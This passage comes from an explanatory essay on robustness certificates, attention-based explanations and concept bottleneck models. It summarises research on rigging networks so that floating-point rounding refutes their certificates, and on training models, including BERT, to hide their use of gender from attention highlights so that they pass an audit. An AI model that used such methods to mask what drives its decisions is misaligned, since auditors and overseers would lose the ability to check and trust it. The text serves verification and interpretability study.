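Murray then tried to refute certificates for ordinary test images at the radii that the certifier's developers had used. Both images in a pair had to have normal brightness levels, from 0 to 255. A gradient attack refuted no certificates for the three naturally trained networks. The search could have missed some, but probably few or none. To refute a certificate, the rounding errors at the two images have to exceed both the margin to spare and the certifier's built-in conservatism, and in these networks the errors are tiny.

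An adversary who chooses the weights can make the rounding errors large. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and gave the output layer a second bias that cancels the effect. In exact arithmetic the outputs hardly change, and because L does not depend on the biases, the certificates hardly change either. But near one million, single-precision numbers are a sixteenth apart. Adding a million to 3.14 gives 1,000,003.125, and subtracting it again leaves 3.125. The output layer then adds up many of these large values, which introduces further rounding errors in proportion to their size. Together, these errors increased the gap between the exact and actual outputs about a millionfold.

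The rigged network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original, and the certifier accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network labeled differently.

| Dataset | Radius | Added bias | Certificates refuted, natural network | Certificates refuted, rigged network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
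| MNIST | 0.3 | 1 million | 0 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 3 million | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 4 million | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The counts for the rigged networks are minimums, since the search was not exhaustive.

The practical danger therefore depends largely on who supplied the weights. Rounding poses little risk at these radii to developers who certify their own honestly trained network and run it in single precision. But a regulator or customer who receives a network from someone with a reason to cheat cannot rely on a certificate that assumes exact arithmetic. A bias of a million is easy to spot, but Zombori and colleagues disguised their weights, which suggests that an attacker might find less obvious ways to get the same effect.

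### The cost of allowing for rounding

A larger L would not fix the problem. However close two inputs are, rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount, so no constant multiplied by the distance can cover it. Murray instead keeps L for the exact network and separately calculates how far rounding could move the outputs. The calculation goes through the network layer by layer. At each layer, it multiplies the error so far by roughly the most that the layer can stretch its input, and adds the layer's own rounding error. It also checks that no number grows too large for the computer to store. The new test certifies an input x only if, for every rival label,

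margin at x − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where E₁ is the most that rounding could have changed the margin at x, and E₂ is the most that it could change the margin anywhere within ε of x. Suppose the margin is 2, L is 5 and ε is 0.3. The old test leaves 0.5 to spare. The new one still certifies x if E₁ and E₂ are 0.1 each, but not if they are 0.3 each.

The new test rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. It certified no images on the rigged networks at the standard radii, including the many for which the search had found no counterexample. On networks that are not rigged, the drawback is the share of inputs that lose their certificates. Murray can restore some of these certificates by also running the network in double precision and measuring the actual rounding error at x, which is usually much smaller than the worst case.

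| Task | Certified, assuming exact arithmetic | Certified, allowing for rounding | Certified, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics data | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

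Murray calls the loss small on every task except CIFAR-10. That understates the loss on the physics task, which is six percentage points before measurements. On CIFAR-10 the loss is 27 points. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 combines large inputs with a small radius. As vectors, its images are about 207 times as long as the radius to be certified, compared with 35 times for the 62-class characters. The size of the network does not explain the loss, because a network with the same architecture loses only about one point on the characters.

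Numerical precision matters even more than the task. Allowing for rounding removed no certificates in double precision, but in half precision the test certified nothing.

The method takes at most a few minutes to prepare for each network, then certifies each input in milliseconds on a laptop. Murray compared it with ERAN, the only other public verifier known to account for rounding in networks of this size. ERAN, in its standard single-precision mode, verified at most 0.02% of test images on four of the five image tasks.

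Murray's error limits hold for any order of addition, so the method does not have to search for the worst order, the step Szász and colleagues suspected was intractable. The method assumes standard rounding and does not yet cover some hardware-specific shortcuts or networks with smooth activation functions. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python, so programming errors are still possible.

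## Do attention weights show why a model decided?

Some structural arguments are about whether people can see how a model reached its answer, whereas certificates are about whether the answer can change. The best known of these arguments concerns attention, a component of nearly every modern language model. Attention produces a number for each word that looks like a measure of the word's importance.

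A network that reads text first turns each word into a list of numbers called a hidden state. An attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight between 0 and 1, with all the weights adding up to 1, and computes the weighted average

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

where hᵢ is the hidden state for word i and αᵢ is its weight. The network calculates new weights for every text, by scoring each hidden state and putting the scores through a softmax. In a simple classifier, the final layer receives only c.

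The structural argument is that the words with the largest weights must have mattered most, because the answer depends only on c, and c combines the words in proportion to their weights. On this view, software can explain an answer by highlighting those words. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quote an earlier paper's view that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and say such claims were common.

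### From hidden states to words

The weak step in the argument is treating weights on hidden states as weights on words. Suppose a text has two words, and their hidden states are single numbers, 1.00 and 1.02. The numbers are close because each hidden state also carries information about the other word. Attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of 1.002, and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give 1.018. Swapping the weights changes which word is highlighted, but it changes the result by less than 2%.

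Hidden states often become similar because networks mix information between words before the attention layer. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. A bidirectional one does this from both ends of the text, so every hidden state can reflect every word. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, mix information between words through many successive attention layers, each with several parallel sets of weights called heads.

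Even if each hidden state represented only one word, the weights would not reliably rank words by their influence on the answer. A hidden state of 100 with a weight of 0.01 adds 1 to the average, slightly more than a hidden state of 1 with a weight of 0.99. Weights are also never negative, so a large one doesn't show whether the word counted for or against the answer. The inference premise is therefore false even in this ideal case. In most real networks, hidden states mix information from several words, so the implementation premise is false too.

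### Comparing, shuffling and erasing the weights

This reasoning shows that attention weights can mislead, but not how often they do. Jain and Wallace tested this on film reviews, hospital notes, news stories and other texts, mostly using a bidirectional recurrent network with one attention layer. They ranked the words in each text by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others. The first was based on the gradient, which measures how much the output responds to a small change in each word while the attention weights stay fixed. The second, called leave-one-out, was based on how much the output changed when each word was deleted.

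The table gives the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ), which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Two rankings with a τ of 0.37 agree on the order of about two-thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. The last column is for a simpler network that computes each word's hidden state separately, without mixing in information from other words. Ranges cover the two classes in each task.

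| Task | Recurrent network, gradient | Recurrent network, leave-one-out | No mixing, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Online posts, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital notes, diabetes or not | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital notes, type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

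The much higher figures in the last column suggest that mixing causes a large part of the problem. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention, though Jain and Wallace do not treat either measure as the truth about a network.

They then kept the hidden states fixed and changed the weights. One negative review contained the words "what a waste of time", and the network put a large weight on "waste" and gave the review a 1% chance of being positive. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved that figure by 0.6 percentage points. A deliberate search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and still gave 1%. In every task, the search found many texts for which almost completely different weights left the output nearly unchanged. Notes on patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words in them determine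 the answer, and taking weight away from those words did change the output.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that the weights correctly rank the hidden states by importance, whatever words those states represent. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's answer changed. In networks that weigh whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text, the answer changed in only about 9–14% of cases. This is weak evidence by itself, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

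They therefore removed hidden states in order of weight until the answer changed, then repeated this with other orders. Attention usually beat a random order, so the weights carry some information. But in every network that mixed words, the gradient order changed the answer sooner than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Some networks that weigh individual words kept their answer until nearly every word was gone, so an explanation listing the removed words would be very long. In networks without mixing, far fewer removals changed the answer, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better.

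### Can anyone detach the weights from the model?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace overrode that component and searched for weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to match a single output, which makes its success unsurprising. Nobody had shown that any one network would produce such weights by itself.

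Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention by giving every word the same weight. They scored the networks with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. They dropped the two tasks of sorting news articles and online posts, because shuffling weights that a network hardly needs proves little.

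Next, they trained the same network eight times from different random starting points. The weights barely changed on single sentences from film reviews. On notes from patients without diabetes, they varied a lot even without tampering. This variation makes the alternative weights for those notes less remarkable.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained an adversary, a complete network, to match the original's outputs with attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews it scored 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902, although its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 out of a possible 0.693. On the diabetes notes, a similar difference lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that networks with very different attention weights can be equally accurate on some tasks. But such networks are harder to find than the search on individual texts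 had suggested.

In their last test, they imposed weights from various sources on a simple network that processes each word separately. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Review sentences | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
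| Original recurrent network | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Adversary | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The simple network did better with the original network's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights do identify words that are useful for the task. This doesn't show that the original network used those words. On film reviews, the adversary was just as accurate even though its weights were a poor guide to which words were useful, presumably because its hidden states had carried the information elsewhere.

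### Unique or faithful?

Much of the disagreement comes from treating uniqueness and faithfulness as one requirement. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "a waste of time", and either phrase alone would make the model classify it as negative, then an explanation that highlights only one is incomplete but not false. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that attention provides an explanation, not the only one. Jain and Wallace concede that their search may sometimes have found a second valid explanation.

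In the example with 1.00 and 1.02, however, both sets of weights are misleading, because neither hidden state represents only one word. Alternative weights exist both here and in the harmless case, so an explanation that isn't unique may still be faithful.

Faithfulness matters more for safety than plausibility, because someone checking a model for bias needs to know what the model used. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of other explanations doesn't count against it. But they also say that their adversarial models should worry anyone who expects attention to give the one faithful explanation. To test faithfulness directly, researchers need a case where they already know which words the model relies on.

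### Hiding a model's reliance on gender

In one experiment from *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), a network read short biographies and decided whether each person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which encouraged the network to use gender. A recurrent network was 96.4% accurate with words such as "she" and "Mr." in the text and 93.3% accurate without them.

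They then added a penalty to the training loss for any attention on the gendered words:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total weight on the listed words)

where λ sets how much the penalty matters. The share of attention on those words fell from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The method also worked on BERT, an early transformer. In a task where pronouns alone determined the correct label, BERT's average attention on them fell from 80.8% to under 0.001%. Its accuracy was still 99.9%, compared with 72.8% when it could not see the pronouns. In one task of four, judging film reviews padded with an irrelevant sentence, the simpler networks lost much of their accuracy when they tried to hide what they used, but BERT did not.

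Two mechanisms partly explain how networks can use the pronouns while giving them tiny attention weights. After training a recurrent network on the pronoun task, Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero, and the network still got over 99% of cases right. The neighbouring words' hidden states must therefore have contained the information. In the same test, the accuracy of a network that doesn't mix information between words fell to about 50%. Training had made the pronouns' hidden states in that network much larger, so even tiny weights were enough.

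Three graduate students looked at highlighted biographies and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said yes for 66% of predictions with the ordinary network's weights and for none with the manipulated weights, although both networks used gender. They rated the manipulated highlights nearly as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4). The sample was tiny, but the students' answers hardly differed.

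The ordinary network's attention weights usually pointed to something it used, so this experiment doesn't show that attention weights are misleading by default. They are least reliable as evidence when whoever trained the model has a reason to cheat, such as wanting to pass an audit. The same was true of the certificates that the rigged networks kept.

Text classification may be an unfair test of attention weights, since it often hardly needs attention, but translation does need it. Pruthi and colleagues trained an English-to-German translator to put less weight on the English words that matched each German word. That weight fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, while the translation score (BLEU) fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. With no attention, the score was 14.9. Reducing the weight further, to 1.1%, lowered the score more clearly, to 20.6.

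### Methods designed to measure a word's effect

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone should repair attention as an explanation when input-attribution (saliency) methods already aim to show which words affected an answer. Most of these methods cover the whole computation from the input words to the final answer, while attention weights describe only one point in it.

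The simplest way to estimate a word's influence on the output is to multiply its input numbers by their gradients. A gradient can be close to zero when a network is very confident, as happened in defensive distillation. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient over a series of steps from a blank text to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output score, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. Occlusion removes a word and measures the change in the output. The gradient methods take little more effort than reading the attention weights, while occlusion requires running the network once more for every word.

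Bastings and Filippova do not endorse any particular method, and they list known problems. Deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the training data, so the model may react to its strangeness rather than the missing word. Other researchers had found some of the methods unreliable. Even accurate scores for single words reveal little about how words work together, as "not" and "bad" do in "not bad".

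In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested nine explanation methods on six tasks, with models that included two transformers. They removed the input that each explanation ranked highest and measured how the model's confidence changed. If the explanation had marked that input as supporting the answer but the model became more confident without it, the explanation had the direction wrong. Nearly all the methods made such errors. Raw attention was among the worst because its weights are never negative, so they can't show that an input counted against the answer. Multiplying the weights by their gradients, which can be negative, greatly reduced the problem.

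### Evidence from transformers

Most of the early tests used small recurrent networks, so their results might not apply to current language models. Transformers have many more attention weights to inspect, which could help explain their decisions, but they also have many more layers that mix information from different words, which could make the weights harder to interpret.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested five transformers with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model a passage that contradicted what it had learned in training, for example one that placed the headquarters of a Welsh football club in Ankara instead of Newport. If the model answered "Ankara", it must have used the passage. The researchers then checked how well the five highest-scoring words in an explanation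 showed whether the model had used the passage or what it had learned in training.

Attention from the most influential head in the last layer removed only about 9% of the uncertainty. Integrated gradients did no better, although both methods had scored well on standard faithfulness tests. Occlusion typically removed about 20%, but its results varied a lot between models and datasets.

The best method overall also displays attention weights, but it searches every layer for the head that does most to raise the chosen answer's score above a rival answer's. This removed about 16.5% of the uncertainty when the passage contradicted the model's memory, and about 25% when the model had to choose between two passages. The method only works if both candidate answers are known in advance. All four methods had a position bias with long passages. The two based on attention favoured the earlier passage,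 and the other two favoured the later one.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed the weights inside four small transformers so that the models put 16–24% more attention on articles, prepositions and punctuation, which in theory help a model keep track of context. Two models did no better, and one improved over short distances but got slightly worse over longer ones. The fourth seemed to get worse, but they ran that test only twice. They confirmed the extra attention only for words five positions back, so the results over longer distances are less certain.

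They also claim that how quickly a model's attention fades with distance does not predict how well it retrieves facts. Their main comparison doesn't support this. Attention fades faster in LLaMA-3.2-1B than in OPT-1.3B, and LLaMA also retrieves fewer facts (58.5% compared with 84.0% at a distance of 80 tokens), as you would expect if faster fading meant worse retrieval.

Transformers also put a lot of attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever they are, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, average attention at the distance that reached the first token was 3.7 times the average at five tokens back. A heatmap of these weights would make the first token look crucial.

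Two other studies compared attention with behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why models sometimes say a word they were told not to say. Attention on the words "Do not" averaged 0.006 whether the model obeyed or failed, and attention on the forbidden word barely differed (0.012 and 0.011). *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of text inserted while a language model was malfunctioning. The kind that drew the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect drew less.

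The first two of these studies used models far smaller than the leading ones. But larger transformers generally have more layers that mix information between words, so there is little reason to expect their raw attention weights to explain decisions more faithfully.

### What the weights are good for

Attention weights accurately describe one step of the computation, namely how much of each hidden state a head takes in, so they are useful for studying what individual heads do. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) reviews work on BERT that found that some heads attend to words a fixed distance away and others link grammatically related words.

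Such patterns suggest hypotheses about how a model works. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how researchers moved from displaying the patterns to testing them, by changing a head and observing the effect on the output. Developers can also make the weights more informative. Bastings and Filippova describe a training method by Mohankumar and colleagues that keeps a recurrent network's hidden states from becoming too similar, as they were in the two-word example. After this training, erasing the highest weights changed the network's answers sooner.

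People may find even unfaithful highlights helpful. In one experiment that Bastings and Filippova cite, people finished a task faster with highlights from attention that researchers had trained for the purpose. An experiment can test this kind of helpfulness directly by measuring how well people do the task.

Anyone who cites attention weights as the reason for a model's decision needs a separate test of that claim. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) predicts which laws apply to a legal case and still presents attention as a partial explanation. But it also removes the sentences with the highest weights and checks whether the prediction changes. Similarly, a company that wants to show that gender doesn't affect its hiring model's decisions could change the gendered words in each application and report how many decisions change.

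## Do models built to be interpretable use what they display?

Attention makes networks more accurate, and its use as an explanation is at best a side benefit. Some designers instead set out to build models whose decisions people can follow.

The best-known argument for models built to be interpretable is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The usual alternative is to train a model too complicated to follow, called a black box, and then explain it with a simpler model that imitates its answers. Rudin objects that the simpler model must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the black box, people could use it instead. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which.

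Even a model that accurately imitates another model's outputs can reach them for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

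An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation. Rudin also says it doesn't have to be less accurate. Three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. The rules also leave less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

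Anyone can check a three-rule model by hand. For images and text, it is much harder to check that a model uses what it displays, because a network has to turn pixels or words into something readable before reasoning with them. Jacovi and Goldberg, who want designers to verify such claims, point out that researchers once called attention "inherently interpretable" too. They give the example of a judge who relies on the explanation for a prediction of reoffending. If that explanation is convincing but unfaithful, that may be the worst outcome.

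### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts, then predicts its answer from those alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and another that identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. In symbols, the answer is

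ŷ = f(g(x))

where g turns the image x into concept scores and f, the label predictor, turns those scores into an answer. Because f never sees the image, the argument goes, the concepts explain the answer. People can also correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the x-ray, she can change that concept and get a new grade.

Koh and colleagues trained their models in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from the scores that g produces. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

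loss on the answer + λ × loss on the concepts

so a small λ gives priority to the answer. The jointly trained model misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network and 24.0% for the independently trained model. On x-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network. The bird models also got about 97% of individual attributes right, which Koh and colleagues took as a sign that the models' concepts matched the real ones.

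Even a model with accurate concepts can use information it doesn't display, because a concept score is usually a probability rather than a yes or no. Suppose "has wings" scores 0.91 in photographs of one species and 0.97 in those of another. Both species have wings, so the concept is right every time. But the label predictor can tell the species apart by splitting the scores at 0.94, even though the difference has nothing to do with having wings. This is called leakage, in which information about the answer passes through the readable layer without being part of its stated meaning.

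Leakage also means that correcting the model with true information can make it worse. If someone confirms that a bird has wings by setting the score to 1, both species end up above 0.94, and the model mislabels every bird of the first species.

### Leakage without any incentive to cheat

Joint training encourages leakage because g can lower the total loss by encoding hints about the answer in the scores. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage happens even without this incentive. Its model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The dataset contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were always false and accuracy should not have exceeded 50%. The label predictor still reached 69%, even though the researchers had trained the concept predictor beforehand,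 without any exposure to the odd-or-even task.

The probability assigned to "four" depends on how close an image is to the boundary between "four" and "not four". Some digits look more like a four than others do, so this probability also gives a rough idea of what the digit looks like. It had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone correctly predicted whether a digit was odd or even 86% of the time.

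In another test, three independent yes-or-no concepts determined the answer, which was "yes" if at least two of them were true. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model labels for only two. When exactly one of those two is true, the answer depends on the third, so the two labeled concepts aren't always enough to determine it. The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. An ordinary network given the true values of the two labeled concepts reached 0.875, the maximum those values allow. The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third concept.

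Adding an unlabelled slot for the missing concept did not help, because the slot did not reliably capture that concept. A method that makes the concepts uncorrelated did not help either, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, attribute the digit result to unfamiliar inputs. A network that has learned only about fours and fives has no sensible way to score a three. Their "leak-proof" model therefore rejects images too far from its training examples. This could prevent leakage in the digit test, but leakage also occurs on inputs similar to the training examples, which such a filter is designed to let through.

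### When true concepts make the answer worse

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) repeated the bird experiment and counted how often a model got all 112 attributes of a photograph right.

| Bird model | All attributes right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Joint training, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
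| Independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Yes-or-no concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no concepts, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The model in the first row, which uses the λ that Koh and colleagues had chosen for birds, usually named the species but got all 112 attributes right only 0.1% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a model that got each attribute right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 112 right only about 3% of the time. Correcting the attributes gave stronger evidence. As Havasi and colleagues replaced predicted attributes with true ones, the jointly and sequentially trained models quickly got worse, and they still mislabelled birds after receiving every true attribute. The models with independent training or yes-or-no concepts improved.

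The simplest fix is to pass on only a yes or a no, so that 0.91 and 0.97 both become "yes". This usually lowers accuracy, for two reasons. First, a model that predicts each concept separately can't account for impossible combinations, such as an animal with both fur and scales. Havasi and colleagues therefore predicted the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions to make each new one. This closed most of the accuracy gap on birds, although training took roughly five times as long. Second, the named concepts may not contain enough information, so the team also added a side channel of unlabelled yes-or-no concepts, which an operator can leave out when an answer must depend only on the named concepts.

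Rounding the scores does not by itself guarantee that the bottleneck carries no extra information. Eight yes-or-no values are enough to give each of 200 species its own code, and the bird model has 112. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the images than they expected. The two parts of the models that Havasi and colleagues tested were also trained separately, so nothing in training pushed the concept predictor toward such a code.

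### Measuring leakage

A model can have leakage and still score perfectly on the usual accuracy measures. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that identified computer-generated shapes. Both got every concept and every answer right. When the researchers supplied the true concepts, one model still got every answer right, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of what its kind of label predictor could achieve.

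They propose measuring leakage directly. Let cᵢ be the true value of a concept, ĉᵢ the model's score for it, and y the correct answer. The entropy H(y) is the amount of uncertainty about the answer, and the mutual information I(a; y) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once a is known. The leakage from the answer into concept i is then

max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the wings example, knowing that a bird has wings doesn't help identify which of the two species it is, so I(cᵢ; y) is 0. The score is enough to determine the species, so I(ĉᵢ; y) equals H(y) and the leakage is 1, the maximum. A companion measure quantifies how much information each score contains about the other concepts.

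Across six sets of experiments, the first measure correlated at 0.54 to 0.84 with the accuracy models lost when given true concepts. Leakage was generally higher when the list of concepts was incomplete, when λ was small, or when the label predictor was too simple for the task. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it in models that pass on probabilities. Parisini and colleagues add that a model that gets worse after corrections is certainly leaking, but one that improves may be leaking too.

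An easier test to run is to scramble the concept labels before training, so that they no longer mean anything. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than chance. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied this test to several designs. Models with yes-or-no concepts stayed at or near chance. A label-free bottleneck, which gets its concept labels from other AI models instead of people, was almost as accurate with scrambled concepts as with real ones. Its accuracy also fell sharply when it received all the true concepts.

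### Random concepts that work almost as well

Labeling every image with dozens of concepts by hand is expensive, so many designers now add the bottleneck to a network that is already trained. They freeze the network and add a layer that computes each concept score as a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. The concept labels come from a separate collection of images or from a vision-language model, which can match images with words.

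In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced these weights with random numbers. The resulting "concepts" were meaningless, but as their number grew, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, approached the original network's. Published designs with meaningful concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random ones.

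For example, suppose the network's internal numbers are a and b, and the two random concepts are 3a + b and a + 2b. If both scores are 5, the label predictor can solve for a = 1 and b = 2, then predict the same label as the original network. A real network has many more internal numbers, but they tend to vary together, so a moderate number of random sums can be enough to recover them.

High accuracy therefore can't show that the concepts mean anything. Schmalwasser and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the trained label predictor with a fixed rule that gives the right answer whenever the concepts are right. They used artificial images, each showing a single object with a known shape, colour and texture. Random guessing among the 36 classes would be right 2.8% of the time.

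| How the concept layer learned | Concepts right | Answers right, trained predictor | Answers right, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained predictor's accuracy did not reveal any of the failures. In the last row it was always right, although the concepts it received were nearly useless to anyone who took them at face value. A concept layer can get 85% of concepts right and still be this bad, because most concepts are absent from any given object and "no" is usually correct. That row is an extreme case, because Grounding DINO had learned from natural photographs and struggled to recognise geometric shapes.

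Random labelling errors did little harm because they tend to cancel out in training. Systematic errors do not cancel out, so if a labelling model labels a boat wherever there is water, the concept layer will learn to label water as a boat. A designer who borrows concepts from a different set of images can get some warning of poor performance by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The more easily the classifier could do this, the worse the borrowed concepts did on the new images, with a correlation above 0.9.

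### Is all leakage bad?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. Training rewards each score for containing its concept but does not penalise it for containing anything else, so in the worst case a score could encode the entire image. The architecture forces everything through the concept layer, but nothing restricts what information that layer carries. This is a failure of the implementation premise, since the idealised model's concept layer carries only the named concepts. Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty for any information in a score that its concept does not account for.

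*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that removing all leakage would make these models useless for most real tasks. Lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If a model has to recognise reptiles but its concepts don't include scales, it needs another way to get that information. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts leave out and corrections to a concept still have the right effect.

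He tested this on bird identification, using only 22 attributes. A strict model, with independent training and no extra channel, identified 47.6% of birds. Another model used 500 unlabelled numbers alongside the 22 attributes, and its training added a penalty for any wrong answer it gave after receiving the true attributes. It identified 73.3% of birds, predicted the attributes about as well as the strict model, and responded better to corrections. It also seemed to use the attributes in much the same way. On average, 4.31 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were the same as in the strict model, compared with 4.45 between two strict models with different random starting points. Without the extra penalty, the overlap was 2.01.

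This refutes the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but is weaker evidence that the leaky model is as interpretable as the strict one. Comparing the five largest weights reveals little about what the 500 unlabelled numbers do together, which presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with incomplete concepts can't fully explain its answers either.

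The same disagreement comes up over concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga helped to invent and which represent each concept with a list of numbers. Parisini and colleagues found strong evidence of leakage in these models at every setting they tried, while Espinosa Zarlenga points out that the models respond well to corrections. Both can be right, and which matters more depends on what the concepts are for. A radiologist who wants to fix mistakes may be happy with a leaky model that takes corrections well. An auditor checking that a model ignores a patient's race can't rely on race being absent from the list of concepts, because the model may still use it through the leak.

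### "This looks like that"

Prototype networks explain an answer by pointing to similar examples. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first modern one, ProtoPNet, and compared its reasoning to how an ornithologist explains an identification by pointing to telling parts of a bird. ProtoPNet describes each patch of an image with a list of numbers, called its latent representation, and a prototype is a list of the same kind. Near the end of training, the designer replaces each prototype with the latent representation of the nearest patch from a training image, so that people can see what the prototype stands for.

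*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes how ProtoPNet classifies a new image. The network measures the squared distance between each prototype and the patches of the image, converts it into a similarity score, and adds up the weighted scores for each class. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its final layer is a simple weighted sum, it bases its decisions only on prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of real images.

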